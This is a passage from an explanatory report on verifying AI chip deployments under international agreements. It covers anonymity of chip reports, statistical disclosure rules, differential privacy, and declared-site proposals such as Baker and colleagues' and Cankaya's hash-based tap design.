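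B would have taken four weeks to start its chips, and E would have taken seven. If the observer thinks four weeks is three times as likely as seven, the probabilities become 75% for B and 25% for E, which gives an effective size of 1.8.

NVIDIA could make this comparison more easily than anyone else if it ran the verification service, because it already has the sales records. A rival state could buy the same customs data as Bloomberg, but it would also need to count the reports, for example by tapping the verifier's network connection.

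### What breaks the match

The example depends on operators starting all their new chips at once. If A had switched on 40,000 of its chips and left the other 20,000 for later, the count would have been the same, so a careful observer would keep A on the list. The count gives only a minimum size for the delivery.

Storage makes the date less useful. NVIDIA warns in its filing that shortages of land, power and finished buildings could delay customers' projects, and chips may wait in a warehouse until their building has electricity. If a seven-week wait were as likely as a four-week wait, the observer could no longer favour B over E.

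Large orders may also arrive in many shipments, by different routes. An observer can add them up if they all name the same consignee, but the consignee may be a freight company or a server maker that works for several operators. According to NVIDIA's filing, the end customer and the shipping location may be in a different place from the direct customer's headquarters. A server maker might import 100,000 chips and send 60,000 to A and 40,000 to B, and the customs record would show only the total.

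Customs records don't cover the last part of that journey if it stays within one country. A server assembled in Texas for a site in Texas never crosses a border, although some of its parts probably did. Most of the largest known AI sites are in the United States, so customs data are weakest where many of the likely senders are. Resale can also mislead an observer. Because the records list the first buyer, the observer may attribute a report to a company that sold its chips a year ago.

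NVIDIA and its server makers could fill many of these gaps from their own order books, but they might not know about resales. In May 2025, according to Reuters, NVIDIA had publicly claimed that it could not track its products after sale. It has since required foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence.

### Hiding deliveries and finding missing chips

An operator could hide the delivery date by leaving new chips switched off for a while, but this would be expensive. TechSpot gives an average price of $260,000 for the servers that Shreya exported. At that price, 40,000 GPUs in eight-GPU servers would cost $1.3 billion. If the servers lost their value evenly over five years, each month of waiting would cost about $22 million.

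It would be cheaper to let the chips work immediately but start reporting on random dates over the next three months. The reports would then have no clear starting date and, for most of that time, would not show the full number of chips. However, a smuggler would have up to three months to move chips before anyone expected the chips to report. The chips could also prove that they are an approved model without revealing which one. This would hide a new model among older ones, but the verifier could not tell how many chips of each model were in use.

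Keeping names out of customs data costs an importer almost nothing, but it makes the data less useful to others. Communications Daily's *Manifest Confidentiality* explains that confidentiality prevents competitors from identifying an importer's foreign suppliers, and that civil society groups use the same data to uncover forced labour and customs violations. If Shreya had been able to withhold its name from the Indian data, journalists might have seen 1,111 servers leave for Russia without learning who sent them.

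Export control officials at BIS also lack good information. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Reuters that the agency had no idea which exported chips to investigate first. The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence" of its AI chips being smuggled to China, around the time lawmakers proposed the Chip Security Act. The Shreya case shows that thousands of restricted chips can reach a country under sanctions through openly recorded trade, though it concerned Russia and so does not contradict Huang.

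A regulator could use delivery records to check for missing chips without identifying who sent each report. Suppose the sellers' records for the twelve-site example show 2 million chips delivered, but only 1,992,000 report. The 8,000 missing chips could belong to any of the five operators. To find out which, the regulator would need a separate count for each operator, and those counts would also reveal the capacity of the four with no missing chips.

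The regulator could agree to ask for separate counts only if the total gap exceeded some limit. But it would have to set the limit high enough to allow for broken chips. If 1% of the chips failed each year, 20,000 would stop reporting, and a smuggler could easily hide another 8,000 among them.

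## Official statistics: when a published total reveals one firm

A regulator could work only with totals, such as the number of chips that reported in each region, instead of collecting a separate count from each operator. Statistical agencies have long published totals like these for industries with few firms, and they have rules for spotting a total that reveals one firm's figure. The rules are designed to hide each firm's size, which for AI chips means an operator's capacity, from readers who already know which firms are in the industry.

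### Three tests of a total

*Methods for Tabular Data*, a chapter of the US government's manual on protecting confidential statistics, explains the three usual tests. *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, by Linehan and Dineen, lists the same three for Ireland's Central Statistics Office.

The simplest test is a minimum number of respondents, usually three. If only two firms contribute to a total, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's exactly. Some agencies set a higher minimum. The US health statistics agency required five cases and the justice statistics agency ten, according to *Current Federal Statistical Agency Practices*, another chapter of the manual. The test has to count companies, not sites. In the twelve-site example, a total for A1, A2 and D1 covers three sites but only two operators, so D could work out that A has exactly 600,000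 chips at A1 and A2.

Under the dominance rule, an agency withholds a total if the n largest firms contribute k percent of it or more. If one firm makes up nearly all of a total, the total is a good estimate of that firm's figure. The US Agriculture Department's economists, for example, withheld any figure if one respondent accounted for 60% or more of it, unless that respondent gave written permission.

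The p% rule considers how closely a rival could estimate the largest firm. The second-largest firm can do this best, because it has the most to subtract. What remains is the largest firm's figure, x₁, plus the combined figures of all the smaller firms. The manual assumes that the rival knows only that each smaller firm's figure is between zero and twice its true value. The rival's error can then be as large as the smaller firms' combined total, and the agency withholds the figure if

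x₃ + x₄ + … + x_N < (p/100) · x₁

Suppose a regulator publishes a total of 650,000 chips for A1 (400,000), D1 (200,000) and E3 (50,000). D subtracts its own 200,000 and learns that A has at most 450,000, which is 12.5% above the true figure. The total fails a 15% rule, under which E3 would need at least 60,000 chips, but passes a 10% rule.

| Sites in the total | Operators | Largest operator's share | How closely a rival can estimate it | 60% dominance rule | 15% rule |
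|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, D1 | 2 | 75% | Exactly | Fails | Fails |
| A1, D1, E3 | 3 | 62% | Within 12.5% | Fails | Fails |
| A1, B1, D2 | 3 | 53% | Within 12.5% | Passes | Fails |
| B1, C1, D1 | 3 | 40% | Within 67% | Passes | Passes |

The manual prefers the p% rule partly because it protects more consistently. In the third row, no operator has 60% of the chips, but B can subtract its own 300,000 from the total and get as close to A's figure as D did in the second row.

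For AI sites, the p% rule underestimates what outsiders know, since satellite images and delivery records already give them rough sizes. Under a variant called the pq rule, the agency specifies how accurate those outside estimates are. If D can already estimate E3 to within 40%, its error is at most 20,000 chips, so it can estimate A1 to within 5%. For the total to pass a 15% rule under that assumption, its smaller operators would need 150,000 chips combined instead of 60,000.

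Both rules can also account for rivals that pool their figures. However, if every other operator in a total joins the pool, they can calculate the remaining operator's figure exactly. The agency can prevent this only by withholding or altering the total.

### Withholding a second figure

Withholding an unsafe figure does not help if readers can recover it by subtraction. Suppose the regulator divides the twelve sites into three regions:

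| Region | Sites | Chips (thousands) | 15% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | A1, D1, E3 | 650 | Fails |
| Centre | A2, B1, C1, E1 | 850 | Passes |
| South | A3, B2, C2, D2, E2 | 500 | Passes |
| All | All twelve | 2,000 | Passes |

If the regulator leaves out only the figure for the North, anyone can subtract the other two regions' 850,000 and 500,000 chips from the total of 2,000,000 and get 650,000. The regulator must therefore withhold another region's figure, a step called complementary suppression. If it chooses the South, readers learn only that the two regions have 1,150,000 chips between them. The regulator should test that combined figure too. It passes, because A has 500,000 of the chips, D has 250,000, and the other three operators have 400,000. Protecting the North, which has 32.5% of all chips, then means withholding the regional figures for 57.5% of them.

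A table broken down two ways, such as by region and chip model, needs at least two withheld figures in every affected row and column, and even that may not be enough. Agencies check such tables with linear programming, which finds the smallest and largest value each withheld figure could have. The check uses only the published table, so it doesn't account for outside information. Someone who could estimate the South's total to within 50,000 chips from satellite images would also know the North's to within 50,000.

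The manual advises agencies to keep the value of p secret. Suppose readers know that an agency uses 20% both to test totals and to decide how well to hide them, and the table shows that a missing figure is between 80 and 120. They can conclude that it is exactly 100. Under a treaty, this secrecy could cause friction, because operators would probably want to check that the regulator was applying the agreed rule.

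An agency can also use controlled tabular adjustment, which replaces an unsafe figure with a false one and adjusts the others slightly so that the table still adds up. This leaves no gaps in the table, but publishing false regional figures might be awkward for a body whose job is to establish whether states are honest about their chips.

Publishing an updated total each month creates another leak. If the total for all twelve sites rises from 2,000,000 to 2,060,000 in a month when only A was expanding, the increase reveals the size of A's expansion. Both totals pass the 15% rule, but the difference between them comes from a single operator. The regulator would have to test changes as well as totals, or publish less often so that several operators' expansions fell in the same period.

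### The US survey of data centres

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, has experience with industries that have few companies. *Current Federal Statistical Agency Practices*, based on agencies' responses from 2004, describes EIA's standard method as the pq rule, alone or with another test. Each non-zero figure had to cover at least three respondents, and EIA kept its parameters secret.

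In some surveys of energy supply, however, EIA applied no such protection. The public wanted the figures, and there were so few companies, or a few were so dominant, that EIA would have had to withhold much of the regional data. These were the industries that most resembled frontier AI. EIA first announced the proposal and invited comments. If it went ahead, it warned companies on the survey materials that a knowledgeable reader might be able to estimate what they had reported.

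In March 2026, EIA (2026) announced voluntary pilots of a data-centre survey in three regions, where it had identified 196 companies running data centres. Its administrator, Tristan Abbey, wrote to Senator Elizabeth Warren in April that the agency planned a mandatory national survey afterwards. The pilots' questions cover annual electricity consumption, on-site power generation, floor area and servers, according to EIA's (2026) letter.

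EIA proposed the national survey on 27 November. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that it would cover every US data centre designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment, with an estimated 1,400 respondents a year. EIA promises to publish the results only in aggregate, under a 2018 law on confidential statistics. In the notice, EIA does not say whether companies would have to answer. *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, reports that a campus whose buildings share power and cooling would also have to report.

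A national total over 1,400 respondents should be safe, but finer breakdowns might not be. Epoch AI estimates that only two sites have more than 1 GW of IT power, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 and Amazon's New Carlisle. If EIA published a total for sites above that size, each company could subtract its own figure to get the other's. A total for the five largest sites would pass a 15% rule, because the three smaller ones have 2,136 MW between them, far more than 15% of Colossus 2's 1,246 MW.

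The law that protects the answers also requires an agency to use data collected under this kind of promise only for statistics, and not to enforce rules against the company, unless the company consents. A chip regulator could hardly make the same promise, since it would collect reports to act on them.

Companies care about such promises. EIA's *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021) describes an attempt to survey 50 data centre buildings and concludes that reliable estimates would require a good list of sites and the industry's cooperation. In 2024, EIA used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency miners. Kearney reported for Reuters that the agency halted the survey after two mining companies sued, calling it rushed and invasive.

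### When a batch of reports is a total

A statistical agency knows every firm's figure and hides it only from readers. With anonymous chip reports, operators may want to hide their capacity from the verifier too. But if a site's reports arrive together, the verifier can count them, and that count is in effect a total with one respondent. In the twelve-site example, a batch of about 200,000 reports matches only sites A2 and D1.

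The US education statistics agency checks for a similar leak before it releases survey data about schools. Its staff gather every public list of schools they can find and match it against the survey file. If a match narrows a record down to three or fewer schools, they drop or blur some details. A chip regulator could run the same test against Epoch AI's database before choosing a reporting format, and the batch of 200,000 would fail it.

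Padding means adding dummy reports until each batch reaches a common size. Suppose the common sizes are 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000, and every site pads to the next one up:

| Padded batch | Sites that could have sent it |
|---|---|
| 400,000 | A1, B1, C1 |
| 200,000 | A2, B2, D1 |
| 100,000 | A3, C2, D2, E1, E2, E3 |

If the sites in each row are equally likely, the effective size of the anonymity set, averaged over all chips, rises from 1.6 to about 3.6. The twelve sites together send 2.4 million messages a day, of which 400,000 are dummies. Making every site look like A1 would take 2.8 million dummies. The two larger batch sizes would still fail the schools test, because each fits only three sites. Padding all six of the larger sites to 400,000 messages a day would leave six candidates for every batch and would take a million dummies a day in total.

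If the relay shuffles all twelve padded batches together before forwarding them, the verifier can discard the dummies and still count exactly 2 million real reports. It can do this without seeing how many came from each site, provided that the relay and the verifier do not collude. The verifier still cannot tell which operator is responsible for a shortfall.

Reporting in bands hides more, but the verifier no longer gets an exact count. Each site would report only whether it has up to 100,000 chips, up to 200,000 or up to 400,000. The verifier cannot simply trust the operator to choose the band, so someone would still have to count the chips. The verifier could tell from the twelve answers only that the total is between about 900,000 and 2.4 million. A1 could lose 199,000 chips without changing bands. Bands would suit a treaty whose obligations depend on a threshold, such as inspections for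 every site with more than 100,000 chips, but they would be nearly useless for detecting smuggling.

Rounding is a milder version of the same idea. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, has used rounding with a minimum count for census results, and acknowledges that methods like this make the data less useful. If the regulator rounded the total for all twelve sites to the nearest 10,000, an outsider would still learn almost as much about A, but a loss of 8,000 chips might not show in the published total.

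### Noise large enough to hide an operator

Agencies can also add random errors to the data. In one method that the US manual describes, the agency multiplies every figure from a company by a number close to either 1.1 or 0.9, choosing the direction at random for each company. The errors tend to cancel in a total that covers many companies, but they cancel poorly with only five operators. If every multiplier were exactly 1.1 or 0.9, the total for the twelve-site example would typically be off by about 97,000 chips, twelve times the 8,000 missing chips in the earlier smuggling example.

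Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, gives a precise guarantee. It requires every possible published result to be almost as likely without a given participant's data as with it:

P(result | participant included) ≤ e^ε · P(result | participant left out)

The same must hold with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 1, an observer who starts out 50% sure that a participant is included can become at most 73% sure.

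The usual way to meet this requirement for a total is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, in which an error of size x has a probability density proportional to e^(−|x|/b). The average size of the error is b, and the agency sets

b = Δ/ε

where Δ is the most that one participant can change the total. The cost therefore depends on what counts as a participant.

| What the noise hides | Δ (chips) | Average error with ε = 1 | Error as a share of all chips |
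|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 1 | 1 | Almost nothing |
| Site D2 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 2.5% |
| Site A1 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 20% |
| Operator A | 700,000 | 700,000 | 35% |

Less noise cannot hide A, because the total is 2 million with A's chips and 1.3 million without them. If the average error were 50,000, a published total of 2 million would be about 1.2 million times as likely with A as without it (e^(700,000/50,000) = e^14). A regulator could truthfully advertise differential privacy for individual chips, with an average error of one chip, and still reveal every operator whose fleet outsiders could isolate. In practice, Δ would have to cover the largest fleet any operator might have, so the noise might need to be even larger.

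If everyone already knows that A runs AI chips, the regulator need not hide A's existence. It could hide only differences of up to 50,000 chips in an operator's fleet, with an average error of 50,000 chips in the published total. That would usefully obscure A's capacity, but the total would still be much too inaccurate to reveal a loss of 8,000 chips.

Publishing the count repeatedly weakens the guarantee, because independent noise averages out. With enough noise to hide A, a single day's total has a standard deviation of about 990,000 chips. If the fleets did not change, the average of a year's daily totals would have a standard deviation of about 52,000. The regulator can prevent this by publishing rarely, adding more noise each time, or reusing the same noise. Reusing the noise would let readers see changes from one day to the next.

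The verifier could keep the exact count for its own checks and add noise only to what it publishes. This would protect operators from competitors and the public, but not from the verifier. If operators don't trust the verifier, an intermediary could add the noise to encrypted counts, like those in Penrose, before the verifier decrypts the total. The verifier would then have the same noisy total as everyone else, and would need inspections or another source of information to find missing chips.

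## Verification proposals that start from declared sites

The defences described so far hide the operator from the verifier, which also makes missing chips hard to trace. Several proposals for international AI agreements avoid this problem by having large operators tell the verifier where their chips are. These proposals keep the work the chips do secret, including the models, training data, code and customers' messages. In the twelve-site example, the verifier would know that A1 belongs to A and has 400,000 chips, but could not read anything A1 computes.

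Nobody has built a complete system of this kind. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could not verify rules on data centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort.

### What operators would declare

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose two confidential declarations, one listing the large AI clusters an operator owns and the other describing how it uses them. They consider ownership less sensitive than use, because a competitor gains more from a copy of a model than from a list of buildings. A hostile state could use the list to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

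Operators would have to declare once they had thousands of high-end chips, or perhaps hundreds of thousands. Baker and colleagues count all the chips one entity controls, across all locations. Under that rule, a threshold of 200,000 chips would require all five operators in the twelve-site example to declare, although only five of the twelve sites are that large. Harack and colleagues would include small data centres because they assume developers will be able to train one model across many sites with little loss of efficiency.

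### Four designs compared

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check declarations: security features in the chips, taps on the network, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. The technical checks would run on computers that both sides have secured. These computers could take in confidential data but release only a small result, such as "pass" or "fail". Because a tap or sensor could contain hidden spying functions, both sides would vet a simple shared design, and the operator would limit how much the device could transmit.

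Harack and colleagues rely on cryptographic commitments, short strings that each fix a piece of data without revealing it, so that the operator can later prove it has produced the same data. The operator's site sends commitments to the verifier and later sends encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. Computers there check that the data match the commitments and comply with the rules. An ideal version would leak nothing, but Harack and colleagues acknowledge that no real system will be perfect.

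Petrie, Aarne and others proposed Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEGs. According to Baker and colleagues, the 2025 version uses devices that intercept data travelling between chips and compare it with the operator's declarations. Earlier versions emphasised tamper-proof servers that block forbidden work. Such a server could comply with the rules at a site the verifier did not know about, unless the agreement also required a licence that only declared sites could get. Baker and colleagues worry more about someone misusing the enforcement mechanism to disable a rival's chips than about leaks, and mention requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

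*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the most detailed account of what information would leave a site.

| Proposal | Who knows the site | What leaves it | Main concern about the system itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | The verifier | Small results, if the checks run on site | Hidden functions in taps and sensors |
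| Harack and colleagues | The verifier, which inspects the hardware | Commitments, and encrypted data for the neutral data centre | Some leakage is unavoidable in practice |
| FlexHEGs | The verifier, if licences require a declaration | Little, if the servers enforce the rules themselves | Misuse of the power to disable chips |
| Cankaya | The verifier, whose taps are inside | Hashes, results and optional labels | Each fault can leak one bit |

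### Sending out only hashes

Cankaya has two rival states in mind, each of which might try to steal the other's secrets. Like the software measurements in an attestation, a hash changes if any of the data does. In the draft, information moves as follows:

1. Traffic enters or leaves a group of AI servers over a link that the verifier has tapped. The group can be as small as a few hundred chips if they serve users, but may have to be a whole cluster if they train a model.
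2. The tap divides the traffic into batches and computes a hash of each, without interpreting the contents.
3. The hashes leave through a gateway that the operator controls. The gateway converts the light in the fibre into an electrical signal and back, which removes anything hidden in the light itself. Both sides get copies, so the operator can check that the tap sent only hashes, and the verifier can check that the gateway did not alter them.
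4. The operator keeps the traffic itself, or keeps enough information to reproduce it.
5. The verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator feeds the matching data into an isolated audit room on the site, which holds at least three sets of computers. The operator trusts one set, the verifier another and a third party the last.
6. Each set checks the data against the hash, re-runs the computation and tests whether it was allowed. A result leaves the room only if all the sets agree, and if nothing is wrong it may contain only the hashes that the verifier asked about.

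The verifier can learn a lot from a few samples. If a share p of the work breaks the rules, the chance that n random checks all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

After 3,000 checks without a violation, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the work breaks the rules. This holds for a site of any size, so A1 would need no more checks than D2, and the number of checks would not reveal capacity. The calculation assumes that a check never misses a violation in its sample. That is realistic for confirming that a model is on an approved list, but less so for judging whether someone used the model for a forbidden purpose.

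Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. At the average price of the servers that Shreya exported, D2's 6,250 servers would cost about $1.6 billion, so the limits would be roughly $160 million and $16 million. Storing the traffic should be cheap, since Baker and colleagues estimate that storing users' data adds about 0.01% or less to the cost of processing it. They suggest keeping sensitive data for perhaps only days, but Cankaya wants auditors to be able to re-examine old records with better software, which would require keeping the data much longer.

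### A budget for faults

If the computers in the audit room disagree, no result comes out, and the verifier learns that something went wrong. A malicious device could cause a disagreement on purpose to send a signal. Cankaya counts this as one bit per fault and proposes that the two sides agree on a maximum fault rate, beyond which they would investigate.

The draft gives no figure for this rate, but the maximum leak is easy to calculate for a given budget. If at most one check in 1,000 may fail, there are 1,001 possible outcomes, because either no check fails or one of the 1,000 does. A device that could choose among them could send log₂ 1,001, or about 10 bits. If up to ten checks may fail, the maximum is about 78 bits.

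Both figures are far below the trillion bits or more needed to copy a large model. But a single bit can reveal, for example, whether a site has started training its next model. Cankaya warns that even a leak of fewer than ten bits could matter, because the verifier's computers in the audit room handle models and customer data directly. The draft leaves open whether any leakage is acceptable.

A tight budget reduces the leak but allows fewer honest mistakes. Hardware errors alone should rarely be a problem. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found up to about 30 memory errors per billion device-hours. At that rate, D1's 200,000 chips would have about one error a week, and the random checks would cover only a tiny fraction of their work. Software is more likely to cause faults, because re-running a computation must give exactly the same result. A commenter on the draft argued that this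 requirement would slow most work. Cankaya replied that serving a model is normally repeatable under fixed conditions, but that verifying training is a different problem.

### What the hashes and labels still reveal

The verifier cannot read the traffic, but it can count the hashes and note when they arrive. What follows is inferred from the design.

If the two sides agree on a fixed amount of traffic per hash, the number of hashes shows how much data crosses the taps. Cankaya gives the example of a fleet of 200,000 GPUs, the size of D1, that handles 17 billion user requests a day. If D1 handles the same load and every thousand requests produce one hash, it sends 17 million hashes a day. If it then moves half its chips to a training run that sends almost nothing through the taps, the count falls to about 8.5 million. The verifier, which already knew the site's owner and size, can now also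 guess what the site is doing.

The number of hashes alone would be ambiguous. Cankaya assumes that a fleet serving a model 100 times larger would handle about a hundredth as many requests, so a drop in hashes might mean a larger model rather than a training run. File transfers and maintenance also produce hashes.

The taps send no timestamps, because a malicious tap could hide information in their last digits. Instead, both sides record when they receive each hash. The operator's gateway can send hashes in batches or at random times, which obscures short events but not a change that lasts for weeks. Sending hashes on a fixed schedule would hide more, but the operator would need filler traffic that it could explain in an audit.

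Labels would resolve much of the ambiguity. The operator can keep a detailed private record for the audit room and give the verifier a public version that labels, for example, one range of hashes as replies to users and another as a file download. The verifier can then choose which kind of traffic to check. Without labels, it has to request long stretches of hashes to be sure of getting complete files. Labels therefore reduce the data that has to enter the audit room, but they also show the verifier how the site divides its time.

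The hash could reveal familiar content, such as an open model, because anyone with a copy could in principle hash the same file and look for a match. Taps that cut files at arbitrary points would make this difficult. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a similar system that records commitments to encrypted traffic. The encryption should prevent such matches, because the same file looks different each time the operator encrypts it with a new key.

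### Is the operator's name worth hiding?

If every large site is declared and contains the verifier's taps, the verifier can tell which site each report came from, so the anonymity set is a single site. An anonymous signature would then hide only which chip at that site signed.

Supporters of declared sites can argue that operators give up little secrecy, since large sites are hard to hide from satellites anyway. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies have the necessary computing power, and lists the location of computing resources among the things states could verify now or soon. The verifier also needs to know who the operator is to act on a violation.

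Another reason to declare sites is that verifiers may not trust the chips. An anonymous signature is reliable only if its secret key is safe inside a genuine chip. Harack and colleagues see potential for a rapid rollout of confidential computing, a feature that already lets some AI chips process data without revealing it. Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable, and cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's related technologies. Cankaya does not rely on signing keys alone to protect against tampering, and considers physical security at the site essential. If Baker and Cankaya are right, a verifier that distrusts the operator's state could not accept anonymous signatures without inspections, and the inspectors would know whose chips they were inspecting.

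Hiding the operator's name from the verifier therefore seems to have little value under this kind of agreement. Hiding it may still matter in three situations.

**Competitors and the public.** The declarations would be confidential, so other observers would still have to guess. If the verifier announced that one unnamed operator had failed a check, the effective size of the anonymity set in the twelve-site example would be 4.6 for the public and 3.9 for A, if A knew it had passed. Any totals the verifier published would still have to pass the tests that statistical agencies use. But this protection depends on the verifier keeping the declarations secret, and one leaked list would expose every operator. In Cankaya's worst case, the verifier is a government colluding with all its domestic companies, so a foreign operator's competitors would learn everything the verifier learned.

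**Which site ran what.** A might accept that the verifier knows its three sites but still want to hide which one is training its next model. It could mix the hashes from all three before sending them, which would give each hash an anonymity set with an effective size of about 2.6 if the sites produced traffic in proportion to their chips. Cankaya's design makes this difficult because it ties each piece of work to the hardware that ran it, and the verifier needs to notice if a tap stops sending. Audits at each site would also reveal where the data came from. A could use one audit room for all three sites, an option Cankaya considers, but confidential data would then have to leave the site where A produced it.

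**Sites whose location a state keeps secret.** Harack and colleagues recommend research on data centres in containers that armed forces could move to undisclosed places after an inspection. The verifier would know the owner but not the location. An anonymous signature would not hide the location, but a relay might. A delay check would defeat the purpose of keeping it secret. A rival state could also look for the site by comparing pauses in the reports with local power cuts, so most of the metadata problems in the earlier cases would apply here too.

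### What the proposals assume about undeclared sites

Taps at declared sites cannot detect work done elsewhere. Baker and colleagues note that a violator would choose the route least likely to be detected. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a violation at a declared site and a 30% chance of finding a hidden one, the overall chance of detection would be only about 30%.

The proposals differ in how they deal with this:

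- Baker and colleagues would follow random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, and add whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work. They treat satellite images only as a supplement.
- Harack and colleagues rely largely on each state's own satellites and intelligence services to catch incomplete declarations.
- The earlier FlexHEG designs would make hidden servers refuse forbidden work, which requires tamper-proofing that nobody has yet shown to be reliable against a state.
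- Cankaya leaves the problem out of the draft. When a commenter objected that the system needs trusted chip tracking, Cankaya agreed that undeclared data centres were a very important problem, but considered the solutions more political than technical.

Tracking is much easier if the verifier can ask for a particular chip. In the earlier smuggling example, 8,000 of the 2 million delivered chips (0.4%) were missing. If an inspector picks 750 serial numbers at random from the delivery records and asks to see those chips, there is a 95% chance that at least one is missing. Ordinary failures could hide the loss when the regulator only counted anonymous reports, but they need not here, because the operator can show the inspector a broken chip. The inspector also learns which operator cannot produce its chip.

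This method works only for chips in the delivery records. Baker and colleagues expect difficulty with chips bought before tracking began, though they think the verifier could later find out who owns many of them and where they are. For the rest, the verifier would depend on intelligence services and on people willing to report a hidden site. Hundreds of people work on a typical frontier model, which makes a project hard to keep secret, but Baker and colleagues warn that this number could fall as AI takes over more of the work.
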